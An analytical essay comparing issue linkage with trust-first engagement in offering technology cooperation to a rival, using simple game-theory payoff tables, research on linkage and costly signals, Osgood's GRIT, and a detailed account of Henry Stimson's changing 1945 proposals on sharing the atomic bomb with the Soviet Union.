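# Linkage or trust first: how to offer technology cooperation to a rival, from Stimson's atomic proposals to AI talks with China

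## What linkage and trust-first engagement mean

In July 1945 Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, advised President Truman in *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us* to consider whether the United States could safely share its atomic discovery with the Soviet Union before that country gave its people free speech and the other rights in its constitution. By September he had changed his mind. Stimson (1945) wrote in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* that Moscow would resent a demand for these rights so much that they would become harder to achieve, and he proposed a direct offer without that condition.

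His reversal illustrates a general problem in diplomacy. A state that leads in a dangerous technology usually needs its rival's cooperation to control it, because the rival will probably have the technology too before long. The leader can make cooperation depend on concessions in other fields, which diplomats call linkage. Or it can try trust-first engagement, offering cooperation before the rival has proved reliable or conceded anything elsewhere and expecting the offer to build trust. Washington now faces the same choice with China over artificial intelligence.

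### The options

Linkage takes two main forms. A precondition requires the rival to act before cooperation begins, as Stimson's July idea would have done. In a quid pro quo, the two sides exchange concessions on different issues at the same time, as they would if Washington eased its export controls on advanced AI chips while Beijing made commitments on AI safety. The timing matters a good deal to the rival, because a government that meets a precondition makes its full concession with no guarantee that the other side will deliver.

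A leader can also put off the offer. Under a policy of pressure first, it widens its lead or raises the rival's costs, expecting the rival to later accept an agreement it would refuse today.

Other approaches leave outside disputes alone. With reciprocity within the issue, each side's steps depend on matching steps in the same field. For example, one government stops building a weapon if the other does too. In separate talks, the two governments discuss a single shared danger without raising other disputes or trading concessions.

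A trust-first offer can still have conditions, though people often assume it has none. Stimson's September proposal was trust-first because it dropped the demand for Soviet freedoms, but the United States would stop work on the bomb only "provided the Russians and the British would agree to do likewise." So two questions apply to any proposal: does it demand something outside the field, and does it demand a matching step inside it?

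### A worked illustration

The United States and a rival each decide whether to cooperate in controlling a technology, without knowing what the other will choose. The US payoff comes first in each cell. The numbers are invented to illustrate the logic.

| | Rival cooperates | Rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **US cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US refuses** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both governments like mutual cooperation best, which is worth 4 to each, but each fears cooperating alone, which is worth 0. Let p be the chance, in Washington's judgment, that the rival will cooperate. If the United States cooperates, it can expect 4p. If it refuses, it can expect 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Cooperating is therefore the better choice only when p is above two thirds. At even odds, Washington would expect 2 from cooperating and 2.5 from refusing, so it would refuse even though it wants the agreement and the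 rival may want it just as much. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, and distrust is the only obstacle to cooperation in it.

Now suppose Washington adds a political demand that would lower the rival government's payoff by c if met, and withholds cooperation until the rival meets it. A rival certain that Washington will keep its word gets 4 − c from accepting, while refusal leaves both sides at 2. If c exceeds 2, the rival refuses however much it trusts Washington. A smaller demand still makes agreement harder. If c is 1, the rival accepts only if it puts the chance p of US cooperation at three quarters or more, since 4p − 1 must reach 2. The demand has raised the trust required of the rival, which has to move first, from two thirds to three quarters.

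Trust-first engagement has its own weakness, which appears when the payoff for exploiting the other side rises from 3 to 5. Each government then does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever it expects the other to do. It gets 5 instead of 4 if the other side cooperates, and 2 instead of 0 if the other side refuses. This is the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round, a trusting offer fails even if the rival fully believes it, because the rival still gains more by exploiting US cooperation than by returning it.

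Repetition can change that. Suppose each side cooperates until the other cheats and then refuses for good. A cheater gains 1 in the round when it cheats and loses 2 in every later round. If d is the chance after each round that there will be another, a side does no better by cheating when d is at least one third. Inspection can have a similar effect within a single round. If inspectors catch a cheater early enough for the other side to withdraw, both get 2. If they do so with probability q, the cheater's expected payoff is 5(1 − q) + 2q, which is no more than the 4 it would get by cooperating when q is at least one third. Either remedy may be unavailable with a dangerous technology. If cheating gave one side an advantage large enough to decide the rivalry, there would be no later rounds in which to punish it, and some kinds of work are hard to inspect.

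### Linkage as a way to reach agreement

So far in the illustration, linkage has made agreement harder because it has added only a demand. Adding a benefit makes agreement easier. The rival would refuse a political demand that lowers its payoff by 3. But if Washington also grants a trade concession worth 2 to the rival, accepting brings the rival 4 − 3 + 2 = 3, which is better than no deal. Washington also gains if it loses less from the trade concession than it gains from the agreement and the political change together.

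The economists Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, used the theory of exchange to make the general case for linkage. They observed that in most of the well-publicized linkages of the time, countries seemed to be trying to extend a dominant position on one issue to others. They argued that linkage can also serve mutual interests, because governments with different priorities can trade across issues and complete agreements that would fail if each issue were negotiated separately.

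The central concept of Sebenius (1983), in *Negotiation arithmetic*, is the zone of possible agreement, meaning the terms that every party prefers to no deal. Sebenius showed that adding or removing an issue can create or enlarge this zone, but can also shrink or destroy it. In the illustration, a political demand with c above 2 destroys the zone on its own, and the trade concession restores it. Sebenius also warned that extra issues bring complexity and other drawbacks, which may change the result.

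Skeptics doubt that any of this matters much in practice. A rival may read an offer of linkage as weakness. Or governments may add issues only to treaties they would have signed anyway, so linkage looks effective even though it had no effect.

It is hard to answer the skeptics by studying only treaties, because every treaty comes from a negotiation that succeeded. For *Does Issue Linkage Work?* (2012), the political scientist Paul Poast therefore looked for failed negotiations too. He combined a database of signed alliances with his own record of alliance talks that had broken down, compiled from published diplomatic histories. His data for 1815 to 1945 cover 308 negotiations with at least one European power, of which 181 ended in agreement and 127 did not. Economic offers were rare, with 12 of trade and eight of aid.

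Poast studied negotiations from 1860 to 1945, matching each one in which someone offered trade with a similar one in which nobody did. An offer of trade raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. Historians may have left out some offers made in talks that failed, which would make linkage look more effective than it was. When Poast allowed for this, the largest possible effect fell to 23 points. Agreements with trade provisions also seem to have held better. Buffer states, which lie between two hostile powers and are often invaded, escaped invasion and occupation more often when their alliances included trade provisions.

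The same method gives the reverse result for 1815 to 1859, when an offer of trade lowered the chance of agreement by 51 points. The sample is very small, so the figure deserves little weight, but there is a plausible explanation. An offer helps when the other side wants what is offered, and until free trade became an accepted tool of European diplomacy around 1860, many foreigners suspected that Britain was promoting it for its own benefit.

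Poast's findings are decent evidence for the quid pro quo but tell us little about preconditions. Nearly all the governments in his data were choosing allies, while Stimson was dealing with an emerging rival. Those governments were also adding trade to a military bargain, and none was asking a partner to change its political system, a concession that might hurt an autocratic government more than any trade deal could help it.

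### Trust through costly signals

The case for offering first depends on what the offer can reveal. A government seldom knows which version of the illustration describes its rival, the one that gets 3 from exploiting it and would rather cooperate, or the one that gets 5 and would rather cheat. Statements of friendship can't settle this, because both kinds of rival would make them. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) found in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that trustworthy players can reassure each other through their actions if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. A costly signal is an action that a friendly government would be willing to take but a hostile one would not, because the hostile one would lose too much.

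*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) sets out a two-round version of Kydd's model. Each player is either benign, preferring mutual cooperation, or hostile, preferring to exploit the other. "Trust" means the probability that the other player is benign. The players first play over a smaller or larger version of the main issue, see what the other did, and then play over the main issue itself. If the first stakes are very low, a hostile player will cooperate too, hoping to gain more by exploiting the other player later. If they are very high, even a benign player will not risk cooperating. Within a range between these extremes, only benign players cooperate, so cooperation identifies them. This range exists because both types lose equally from being cheated, but only the hostile type gives up a gain by cooperating.

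The width of that range can be calculated from the payoffs Yoder and Haynes use to present the model. When trust is one in three, the stakes of the first step must be between two thirds and twice those of the main issue. When trust is one in ten, they must be between a fifth and a quarter of the main issue's stakes. A suitable first step exists at both levels, and Kydd argued that one always does, however great the mistrust. But a deeply distrustful government has very little room for error in choosing it, and nobody can measure the stakes that precisely in real diplomacy.

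Yoder and Haynes also tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them undergraduates, in a laboratory at Purdue University. The participants played in random pairs for small sums of money. Each knew their own type and the chance that their partner was benign, which was one in three, one in two or two in three. The first-round stakes ranged from one-fifth to twice the second-round stakes.

Over 8,046 observations, the signal worked in the direction Kydd predicted. Benign pairs cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes had been middling. Benign players made fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 percent at the highest, so cooperating at higher stakes was better evidence that a player was benign. But the model also predicted that benign pairs would always cooperate in the second round under 14 of the 18 combinations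 of trust and stakes, and they cooperated far less often than that. When initial trust was low, they failed to cooperate 60 to 80 percent of the time even at middling stakes. Students playing for a dollar are a poor stand-in for governments, but the researchers had deliberately chosen conditions that favored cooperation, and two players who both wanted to cooperate still often failed to.

Reform at home can also signal a government's intentions. Between 1985 and 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev released dissidents from internal exile and loosened restrictions on Jewish emigration, and Western trust in Soviet intentions grew. A government can take such steps even when it deeply distrusts its rival, because the rival can do little to exploit them. This lends some support to Stimson's July instinct that Soviet freedoms would be evidence of Soviet reliability. But reform demanded in exchange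 for atomic knowledge would be much weaker evidence than reform a government chose for its own reasons, because a hostile government might reform just to get the knowledge.

### Osgood's graduated steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood turned a similar idea into a practical program decades before Kydd's model. According to the Harvard Crimson's report *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit of 'Unilateral Initiatives'* (1961), he told Tocsin, a peace group at Harvard, that the arms race offered some hope because the great powers were already geared to respond to each other's moves. They might therefore return concessions as they did threats.

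His 1962 book *An Alternative to War or Surrender* named the method Graduated Reciprocation in Tension-reduction, or GRIT, and set out its rules, which the Clinton St. Quarterly reprinted in 1987. One side begins alone. It announces each step publicly before taking it, presents it as part of a deliberate policy of reducing tension, and invites the other side to reciprocate in some form. The steps must be sincere, since both allies and enemies will soon see through pretense. They should range across regions and fields, including science, culture, trade and law as well as arms, and the opponent should not be able to predict the next one. The first side continues for a considerable time even without a response, but takes larger risks only as the other side reciprocates.

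Those last two rules distinguish GRIT from plain generosity. If the rival does not respond, the program continues, but the steps stay small. According to the Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions 50 years ago and today*, each step should be small and reversible enough to leave US security intact, but large and indisputable enough to convince the adversary that something has changed. Kydd's model puts the same two limits on a first move. Because Osgood was willing to move between fields, GRIT is also somewhat like linkage in reverse, with the initiator spreading concessions across many issues as a linking state spreads demands.

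The usual test case is from 1963, when President Kennedy announced in a speech at American University that the United States would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Five days later, according to the Clinton St. Quarterly, the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech the two governments had agreed on a hotline, and a treaty banning atmospheric tests followed. By autumn the exchange was stalling. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni, whom the magazine quotes, blamed excessive public hopes, objections from West Germany and the approach of an election year. Moscow had also begun to make offers, which Washington had to match or else spoil the mood by refusing.

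It is uncertain whether Kennedy was following Osgood. Sarah Bidgood, a nonproliferation researcher, writes that Kennedy used the method, as President George H. W. Bush did later, and notes that Kennedy's papers list a copy of the book. But according to the Clinton St. Quarterly, Kennedy's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had not heard of GRIT until long afterward and said that Kennedy had no initiatives in mind beyond the speech. The episode is therefore better evidence that a rival may respond to a unilateral step than that governments can run a whole program of them.

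The steps of 1963 also required little sacrifice, since neither government gave up anything that would have closed off its later options. Bidgood cites the scholar Nicholas Wheeler's objection that nothing in GRIT ensures that a rival who has behaved well over small matters will do so when the stakes, and the temptation to cheat, are higher. In Kydd's account, a hostile government may cooperate in the early rounds because doing so requires little sacrifice. Osgood seems to have taken this worry seriously. When he restated his criteria in 1980, he listed ten, and they put much more weight on protecting the initiator if the other side defected.

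## Stimson's first position: Soviet freedoms before atomic sharing

Stimson was 77 in the summer of 1945 and had held high office under five presidents. A Republican lawyer, he had been secretary of war under William Howard Taft and secretary of state under Herbert Hoover before Franklin Roosevelt, a Democrat, brought him back to the War Department in 1940. The historian Malloy (2009), in *Four Days in May*, traces his outlook to his religious convictions, his belief in the rule of law and his experience of the First World War, in which he served as a volunteer at fifty. Stimson hated war and worried that indiscriminate force would leave bitterness that would undermine any later peace.

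Stimson's department ran the Manhattan Project, the secret program to build the atomic bomb. In late May 1945 he decided to make the bomb his main work, and he had real power over it. When General Leslie Groves, who headed the project, tried to avoid showing him the list of target cities, Stimson insisted on seeing it and had Kyoto taken off. But the president and the State Department controlled diplomacy, so Stimson could only advise on what to ask of Moscow.

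### From an unnamed price to four territories

American policy in 1944 was to tell the Soviet Union, its ally, nothing about the atomic bomb. *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945* (Bernstein, 1975) shows that the Danish physicist Niels Bohr argued against this policy to Roosevelt in August 1944. Bohr told him that the Soviets could build atomic weapons by themselves, so only an early approach to Moscow could prevent an arms race. Roosevelt indicated that he agreed. Less than a month later, he and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, signed an agreement at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park that rejected Bohr's idea.

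On 31 December Stimson and Roosevelt discussed Soviet spying on the project. Stimson had warned the president in 1943 that spies were already sending vital secrets to Russia, but he now believed they had learned nothing of real value. According to the diary entry Bernstein quotes, Stimson said he did not expect to keep the secret permanently and was troubled by the possible effect of withholding it. He still wanted to withhold it until Washington was sure of getting "a real quid pro quo from our frankness." Roosevelt said he thought he agreed.

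Neither man named a concession. Stimson proposed to trade only information, which would lose value to Moscow as its spies learned more, so holding out for good terms was also risky.

Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Stimson had to explain the bomb to Harry Truman, who had known almost nothing about it. His briefing paper of 25 April, reproduced in Wellerstein's *The Most Awful Responsibility*, warned that the United States almost certainly could not keep its monopoly indefinitely. Yet in his diary entries for 14 and 15 May, summarized in Burr's *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (2005), Stimson wrote that Washington held "a royal straight flush" because the Soviets needed American industry and the bomb would be unique. He also called the bomb the "master card" and thought it would be terrible to gamble for high stakes without it. Bernstein reads this as advice to delay some negotiations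 until after the first atomic test, when Washington would know how much it had to concede, rather than as a plan for a confrontation.

By 6 June the proposed bargain included a larger American offer and larger demands in return. Stimson raised with Truman the "quid pro quos" that Washington should require for taking the Soviet Union into an atomic partnership. Truman replied that he had been thinking of the same things, which Stimson listed as settling the Polish, Romanian, Yugoslavian and Manchurian problems. Burr gives the same list from Stimson's memorandum of the meeting.

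These were disputes over who would govern and trade in lands near the Soviet border. Soviet troops held Poland and Romania, and Yugoslavia had a Communist government. Roosevelt had promised Moscow concessions in Manchuria, which Japan still occupied, in return for joining the war against Japan. Stimson's worry there was partly commercial. In a diary extract the State Department later published, he recorded repeatedly warning Truman to make sure the Russians did not block American trade through the port of Dairen.

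The June list was ordinary linkage, and it had some advantages as a bargaining position because each item was limited and Washington could have seen whether Moscow had delivered it. But the two men did not define the settlements they wanted or the partnership they might offer in return. Bernstein finds no evidence that they planned an explicit threat, but they understood that Moscow would feel threatened by an American monopoly and might make concessions to end it. Even a friendly offer to share would therefore have put some pressure on Moscow.

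They were not ready to make the offer either. At the same meeting Stimson brought Truman the recommendations of the Interim Committee, a group of officials and scientists advising on the bomb. The committee opposed any talks with Moscow on atomic control until the United States had used the weapon, but two weeks later it favored telling Stalin that the weapon existed.

### What Stimson saw at Potsdam

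In July Stimson traveled to Potsdam, where Truman, Churchill and the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, were meeting to settle the end of the war. The visit turned his attention from Soviet borders to the Soviet system. He wrote in his diary on 19 July that he was deeply struck by "the atmosphere of repression that exists everywhere" under Soviet rule in Germany. He noted that American and Soviet soldiers seemed to like each other, but that people who had to deal with Soviet officials felt very differently.

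That afternoon he talked with two close aides, John McCloy and Harvey Bundy, about why the United States and the Soviet Union kept quarreling. He then dictated "Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us," a response to a few days in occupied Germany and one long conversation. No specialist on the Soviet Union had worked on it.

### Why a police state could not be a safe partner

Stimson began by claiming that the great problem of the future was the stability of Western relations with Russia. He attributed this problem to the difference between a free people and a nation controlled from above by secret police. He argued that two such systems could never have permanently safe relations, because they could not understand each other and because any tightly controlled state is bound to be suspicious. In his view, any permanent international organization that included both could therefore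 fail through misunderstanding.

Secrecy and fear in Moscow certainly made cooperation harder. But Stimson blamed the Soviet system for all the suspicion, even though Washington had given Moscow a separate reason to be suspicious. Roosevelt had meant from the beginning to keep the bomb secret from the Soviet Union as well as Germany, and Stimson knew that Soviet spies had noticed the project. A democratic ally that discovered such a secret would have been suspicious too.

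The wartime alliance is another difficulty for the argument. The two governments had just defeated Germany together, in an alliance that Bernstein describes as based on mutual need, not trust. Stimson could answer that he was writing about permanent relations, and that the need would disappear with the common enemy. That is a fair reply, but it implies that cooperation depends on shared interest. If both governments wanted to avoid an atomic war badly enough, they might cooperate on that while remaining as different as before.

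Stimson next argued that an autocracy cannot have a permanent policy, because its policy is "tied up with the life of one man." Even if Washington reached an understanding with Stalin, his successor might reverse it.

This fear was reasonable, though it did not apply only to dictatorships. Roosevelt had made the Hyde Park agreement with Churchill privately, and someone then misfiled the American copy. According to Bernstein, American officials learned its terms only in late June 1945, more than two months after Roosevelt's death, when the British told them. Stimson's contrast still has some merit, since Truman kept Roosevelt's advisers and largely continued his atomic policy. A bigger problem is that the argument also counts against Stimson's remedy. If a successor could break Stalin's promises on atomic energy, he could also withdraw any freedoms Stalin had granted to get the agreement.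 Stimson did not try to show that freedoms are harder to take back once people have begun to use them, as his argument required.

### The Soviet constitution and the means of pressure

Stimson refused to accept the division as permanent because he thought doing so would almost inevitably lead to a new war and the destruction of civilization. He found hope in the Soviet constitution of 1936. Anyone reading it, he wrote, would think Russia meant to establish free speech, free assembly, a free press and the other essentials of the American Bill of Rights. By proposing it, Stalin had "given us an opening."

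Stimson called the Soviet constitution "proposed," but a Soviet congress had adopted it in December 1936. The government had denied people the rights it guaranteed for more than eight years, which suggested that Stalin did not intend to grant them. The constitution was more useful in diplomacy, because Washington could ask Moscow to honor its own constitution, and a proud government would accept that more easily than a demand to copy the American one.

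Stimson then asked when and how the United States could act "without doing more harm than good." He suggested private talks about the reasons for American distrust, open public discussion, and conditions on anything Russia might request, including territory, loans and bases. He called the question of how far these conditions could go "a serious problem" and thought they might at first only soften the effects of police rule in particular places.

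The items on Stimson's list gave Washington very different amounts of leverage. Washington could grant or refuse the loan the Soviets wanted. But the Soviet army already occupied much of the territory Moscow wanted or could soon take it, so attaching conditions to that territory gave Moscow little reason to comply. In May Stimson had concluded that the Soviets could take most of the concessions Roosevelt had promised in the Far East by force anyway. At Potsdam the army chief of staff, George Marshall, said much the same about Manchuria.

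### The atomic conclusion

Stimson turned to the bomb, which he called X, only in the last part of the paper. He believed that no world organization could control atomic energy effectively if one of its dominant members was a police state without free speech. He therefore advised considering carefully whether Washington could safely share the discovery before Russia put its constitution into effect. If that was a necessary condition, Washington "must go slowly" in disclosing anything or letting Russia participate. Meanwhile, it should keep looking for ways to bring about political change by using its head start and Russia's wish to take part.

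Stimson worded the July paper cautiously, writing "consider carefully whether" and "if" rather than making a flat demand. But he was clearly moving from the quid pro quo he had considered in December and June toward a precondition.

Stimson had combined two arguments that lead to different policies. The first was about safety. In a country without a free press or free speech, a government could build bombs in secret with little fear that a journalist or scientist would expose it. On this reasoning, free speech is partly a means of checking compliance, so the demand was more relevant to atomic control than it first appears. But Washington could have sought the same protection more directly. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, had written to Stimson in September 1944 about the need for international inspection and exchange of information. Stalin would still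 have found laboratory inspections hard to accept, but they would have required much less of him than ending police rule.

The other argument treated the bomb as leverage for reforming the Soviet Union, so safety was no longer the only aim. This could work only if Moscow wanted atomic cooperation more than it feared reform, which was unlikely for a government that relied on secret police to stay in power. The territorial settlements on the June list would have been much easier for Stalin to accept.

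Leverage also depended on how long the American monopoly would last. In May 1945 Bush and Conant estimated that the Soviet Union could build a bomb in about four years, while Groves expected it to take about twenty. Groves's estimate left Washington time to go slowly, but if Bush and Conant were right, the Soviet political system would have to change within four years, before the head start was gone. Their estimate was almost exact, as the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stimson had warned in April 1945 that the monopoly could not last, which should have made him doubt a policy that depended on waiting.

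### Harriman's objection

On 20 July, the day after dictating the paper, Stimson showed it to Averell Harriman, the US ambassador in Moscow. Harriman thought its explanation of the differences between the two countries was exactly correct, but he was pessimistic about getting Russia to change its system in any way. Stimson noted that Harriman had been in Russia for nearly four years and had evidently grown depressed by the situation. Stimson wrote that because he respected Harriman's intelligence, "such a despairing view from him troubled me a great deal."

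Stimson had good reason to be troubled, because Harriman agreed with him about the problem but rejected his solution. If atomic control was impossible with a police state, and the Soviet Union was going to remain one, then going slowly meant never reaching an agreement. By Stimson's own reasoning, that would probably end in war. To avoid this conclusion, he had to either bet that Harriman was wrong or give up the idea that Soviet freedoms had to come first, which he did in September.

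Stimson's views on Japan suggest he already had doubts about remaking other countries. He wanted to disarm Japan but opposed rebuilding its government on the scale the Allies planned for Germany. "I am afraid we would make a hash of it if we tried," he said, in a remark Malloy quotes. The United States was about to defeat and occupy Japan. It would have had far less power to reform the Soviet Union, a victorious ally with a huge army.

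### Truman's reaction

When Stimson gave Truman the paper on 21 July, he told the president that it "was in no sense an official paper" and did not even contain his matured opinions. He described it as an analysis he thought correct, together with a program of what he hoped "might sometime be done." Truman asked to see it on that understanding. When Stimson collected it the next morning, the president said he had read it and agreed with it.

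This reply, which Stimson recorded in his diary, is weak evidence of a policy. Truman had a day with the paper in the middle of a summit. That same day, Stimson brought him Groves's full report on the first atomic test, which Truman said gave him "an entirely new feeling of confidence," so he was probably receptive then to the idea that the bomb could win concessions. Agreeing also committed him to very little, because Stimson had asked him only to think carefully and go slowly. A president's polite assent in a private meeting did not settle much. Roosevelt had told Bohr in August 1944 and Stimson that December that he agreed with them, though they gave him opposing advice.

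Truman's conduct over the next few days supports this reading. On 24 July he casually told Stalin that the United States had "a new weapon of unusual destructive force." He did not say it was atomic, and he asked for nothing in return. Bernstein suggests that Truman had not yet decided on a postwar atomic policy and probably did not want Stalin to press him about sharing. Truman did push harder at Potsdam for the Soviets to open up Eastern Europe, but this demand was closer to the June list than to Stimson's new concern with Soviet freedoms.

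Stimson had his own chance to raise the subject the next day, when he spent 18 minutes with Stalin. In *Conference With Generalissimo Stalin*, Stimson (1945) recorded that he thanked Stalin for supporting the Allied landings in France and hoped for a quick victory over Japan. He said that their countries had never had serious differences and had the same natural objectives. Stalin replied that Russians and Americans easily understood each other. Neither man mentioned free speech, the Soviet constitution or the bomb. A courtesy call was a poor occasion to raise the demand, but Washington never put it to Moscow elsewhere either. How Stalin would have answered is therefore unknown, and Harriman's pessimism is the best contemporary guide.

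## Stimson's second position: an offer without political demands

On 12 September 1945, less than eight weeks after giving Truman the July paper, Stimson read a new memorandum with him. According to Chace (1996), in *Sharing the Atom Bomb*, Stimson insisted that they read it together because so much was at stake. In the memorandum and its covering letter, both dated 11 September, Stimson advised Truman to approach Moscow about the bomb without asking for any change in the Soviet political system.

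### What Stimson kept and what he gave up

Stimson (1945), in *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*, began by reminding Truman of their conversation at Potsdam about sharing the bomb with a police state. He still saw the difficulty and still thought a change in the Russian attitude toward individual liberty was ultimately important, but he no longer thought Washington could use the bomb as "a direct lever to produce the change." He expected Moscow to resent a demand for internal reform so much that making it would reduce the chance of success.

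This reversed the order he had favored in July. He now expected Soviet freedoms to come slowly and did not want to delay the approach until they came. He thought cooperation on the bomb would bring them sooner.

Stimson still expected the American lead to help bring Moscow to an agreement, but only one about the bomb itself. Near the end of the memorandum he wrote that the world credited the bomb to American initiative and productive capacity, and called this "a most potent lever toward having our proposals accepted by the Soviets."

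### Why he changed his mind

Much of Stimson's reasoning in September was old. He had told Truman in April that the American monopoly could not last. When he opened the Interim Committee's discussions that spring, he called the bomb "a revolutionary change in the relations of man to the universe," according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. He held both views while he was still listing the concessions Moscow should make in return for a partnership, so neither explains why he reversed his position. He had changed his mind about how much the United States could gain by bargaining with the bomb and how much harm waiting would do.

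Harriman's pessimism about Soviet reform had given Stimson a reason to doubt that the bomb could be used to bargain for it. *On Active Service in Peace and War*, the memoir Stimson wrote with McGeorge Bundy, says a talk with Harriman persuaded Stimson that he could not bargain for freedom in Russia. This fits the diary's account of their talk on 20 July. But the memoir is a later recollection, and the diary does not show Stimson suddenly changing his mind. He still gave Truman the July paper the day after Harriman criticized it.

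Harriman's next report might even have encouraged a harder line. In a diary entry for 23 July, reprinted in *Chief atom bomb adviser* (2017), Stimson wrote that Harriman had described growing Soviet demands and thought the Russians were "seeking to branch in all directions." Truman told Stimson the same day that the United States was standing firm, and Stimson noted, without recording any objection, that the president was apparently relying heavily on the bomb.

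Chace gives more weight to Hiroshima. He writes that the reports of its destruction shook Stimson, who had never opposed using the bomb to end the war, and that Stimson changed his mind afterward. The timing fits, but Chace infers the causal link. Stimson's diary entry for 9 August, the day of the Nagasaki bombing, is mostly about demobilizing soldiers, publicity and making it easy for Japan to surrender. He did not name either city in the September memorandum.

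The same diary entry describes a decision that may also have mattered. After hearing from Bush, Conant, Groves and others that day, Truman promptly agreed to publish a long scientific report on the making of the bomb. Its drafters had tried to leave out anything that would really help a rival, but publishing the general science still left Washington with less to bargain with. According to Chace, Stimson and McCloy came to believe that the United States had no real atomic secrets, only the practical knowledge of how to build a bomb. Nobody seems to have recorded whether the August decision led them to this view.

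A few days after Hiroshima, Stimson had a small heart attack and decided to resign. In mid-August he left for a rest in the Adirondack Mountains of New York, which gave him time to think. There he asked McCloy to help him write the memorandum, and McCloy did. But McCloy had also joined the July conversation that led to the opposite advice, so his influence alone can't explain Stimson's change of position.

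While they were working, McCloy went to Washington and discussed the ideas with James Byrnes, the new secretary of state. Byrnes replied that the Soviets would need a long time to catch up and that they "were only sensitive to power." He was preparing for a September meeting of foreign ministers in London, where he expected to achieve more with the bomb "in his hip pocket" even if he threatened nobody with it. Stimson spoke to Byrnes on 4 September and found him "very much against any attempt to cooperate with Stalin." Later that day, Stimson told Truman that Byrnes's approach would mean a return to power politics.

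According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Secretaries of State, War, and Navy* (1945), Byrnes told colleagues in October that he had "begged" Stimson not to recommend that the president raise international consultation in a message on atomic energy. Byrnes wanted to see first whether the powers could "work out a decent peace." This was in effect his own precondition, and it was closer to Stimson's territorial list of June than to the demand for Soviet freedoms.

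Stimson was already working on the new proposal when McCloy consulted Byrnes, so Byrnes can't have started the reversal. But he clearly affected the wording. In the memorandum, Stimson warned against negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip," which Chace reads as a reference to Byrnes.

Accounts of Stimson's motives call for some caution because admirers shaped several of them. The New York Review of Books notes that his estate authorized and partly paid for Elting Morison's biography, and that McCloy often called him "my hero statesman." Stimson most likely changed his position because Harriman weakened his hope of bargaining for reform, and Byrnes then showed him what diplomacy would look like if Washington kept the bomb in reserve. Hiroshima probably made the question more urgent to him, but the evidence for that is weaker.

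### The argument against waiting

Stimson started with how the Soviets would see the bomb. Many people saw it as a counterweight to growing Russian influence in Europe, and he was certain the Soviet government had noticed. Britain was already a partner in the project. Unless the United States invited the Soviets in too, he expected them to work feverishly on their own bomb, in "a secret armament race of a rather desperate character." He thought they might have begun already.

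In July, Stimson had blamed Soviet suspicion on the Soviet system. He now recognized that American conduct could add to that suspicion, which meant Washington had some power to reduce it.

Stimson then considered how long the monopoly would last. Robert Patterson, his deputy, who succeeded him that month, later wrote a memorandum also titled *Proposed Action for Control of Atomic Bombs*. It says the experts who built the bomb had told Stimson that the Soviet Union could certainly make one without help in four to twenty years. Four years was Bush and Conant's estimate and twenty was Groves's, and Stimson did not try to choose between them. He argued that the date mattered much less than whether the Soviets would be "willing and cooperative partners" when they got the bomb. That was a good answer to Groves and Byrnes because it held even if they were right about the date.

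Stimson wanted to act at once, even if Washington might have twenty years, because the first approach could embitter relations beyond repair. He wrote that without the bomb, mutual confidence "could afford to await the slow progress of time," but that the bomb required Washington to build that confidence before the arms race was under way.

Stimson admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith and that the Soviets might start producing bombs "a little sooner than they would otherwise." He thought waiting was riskier, because a Soviet Union that had built the bomb in distrust would be much less likely to accept the agreement that the United States might one day desperately need.

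Some invented numbers show what this comparison depends on. Suppose a lasting agreement is worth 100 units to the United States, and a slightly earlier Soviet bomb would do it 5 units of harm. If Washington accepts that harm by approaching Moscow now, the approach is worthwhile if it raises the chance of agreement by more than 5 percentage points. Byrnes would have added a second loss, because he expected the monopoly to win concessions in the peace negotiations. If those concessions were worth 10 units, the approach would have to raise the chance by more than 15 points.

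Byrnes thought that the bomb could win valuable concessions and that friendliness would do little to change Soviet behavior. Stimson thought that any such gains would be small beside an agreement that saved civilization "not for five or for twenty years, but forever," and that how the United States approached the Soviets would greatly affect the chance of reaching one. He gave a plausible reason for this second belief but little evidence. If the Soviet government wanted the bomb for its own purposes, and not mainly out of fear of being left behind, an early offer might have changed very little.

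He had even less basis for his hope that the Soviet Union would become freer. He wrote that closer atomic relations would inspire trust and so speed up the "long process of change in Russia," but he did not explain how. A government that felt safer abroad might have loosened its controls at home, but it might equally have accepted the partnership and kept its secret police, as it had during the war. Still, the case for an early approach did not depend on this hope, because an arms race was dangerous whether or not Russia became freer.

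### The terms

The memorandum was a plan for opening talks, and Stimson wrote that the approach "might" lead to the following exchange.

| The United States would | In return, Britain and the Soviet Union would |
|---|---|
| stop improving and manufacturing atomic bombs | stop such work as well |
| impound the bombs it already had | join it in a promise never to use the bomb in war unless all three governments agreed |
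| share the benefits of future commercial and humanitarian uses of atomic energy | share theirs on mutually satisfactory terms |

The proposal relied on reciprocity within the issue, since each American step depended on a matching Soviet step in the same field. Washington would risk making the first approach, but it would not disarm alone. If Moscow refused to stop work on the bomb, the United States could keep making its own.

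The rule on consent had a precedent in the Quebec Agreement of August 1943. As the Department of Energy explains, the United States and Britain had promised not to use the bomb against anyone else without each other's consent. Stimson's plan would have given Moscow the veto that London already had. The United States and Britain had also agreed not to give atomic information to others without mutual consent, so Washington had a practical reason to consult the British before approaching the Soviets.

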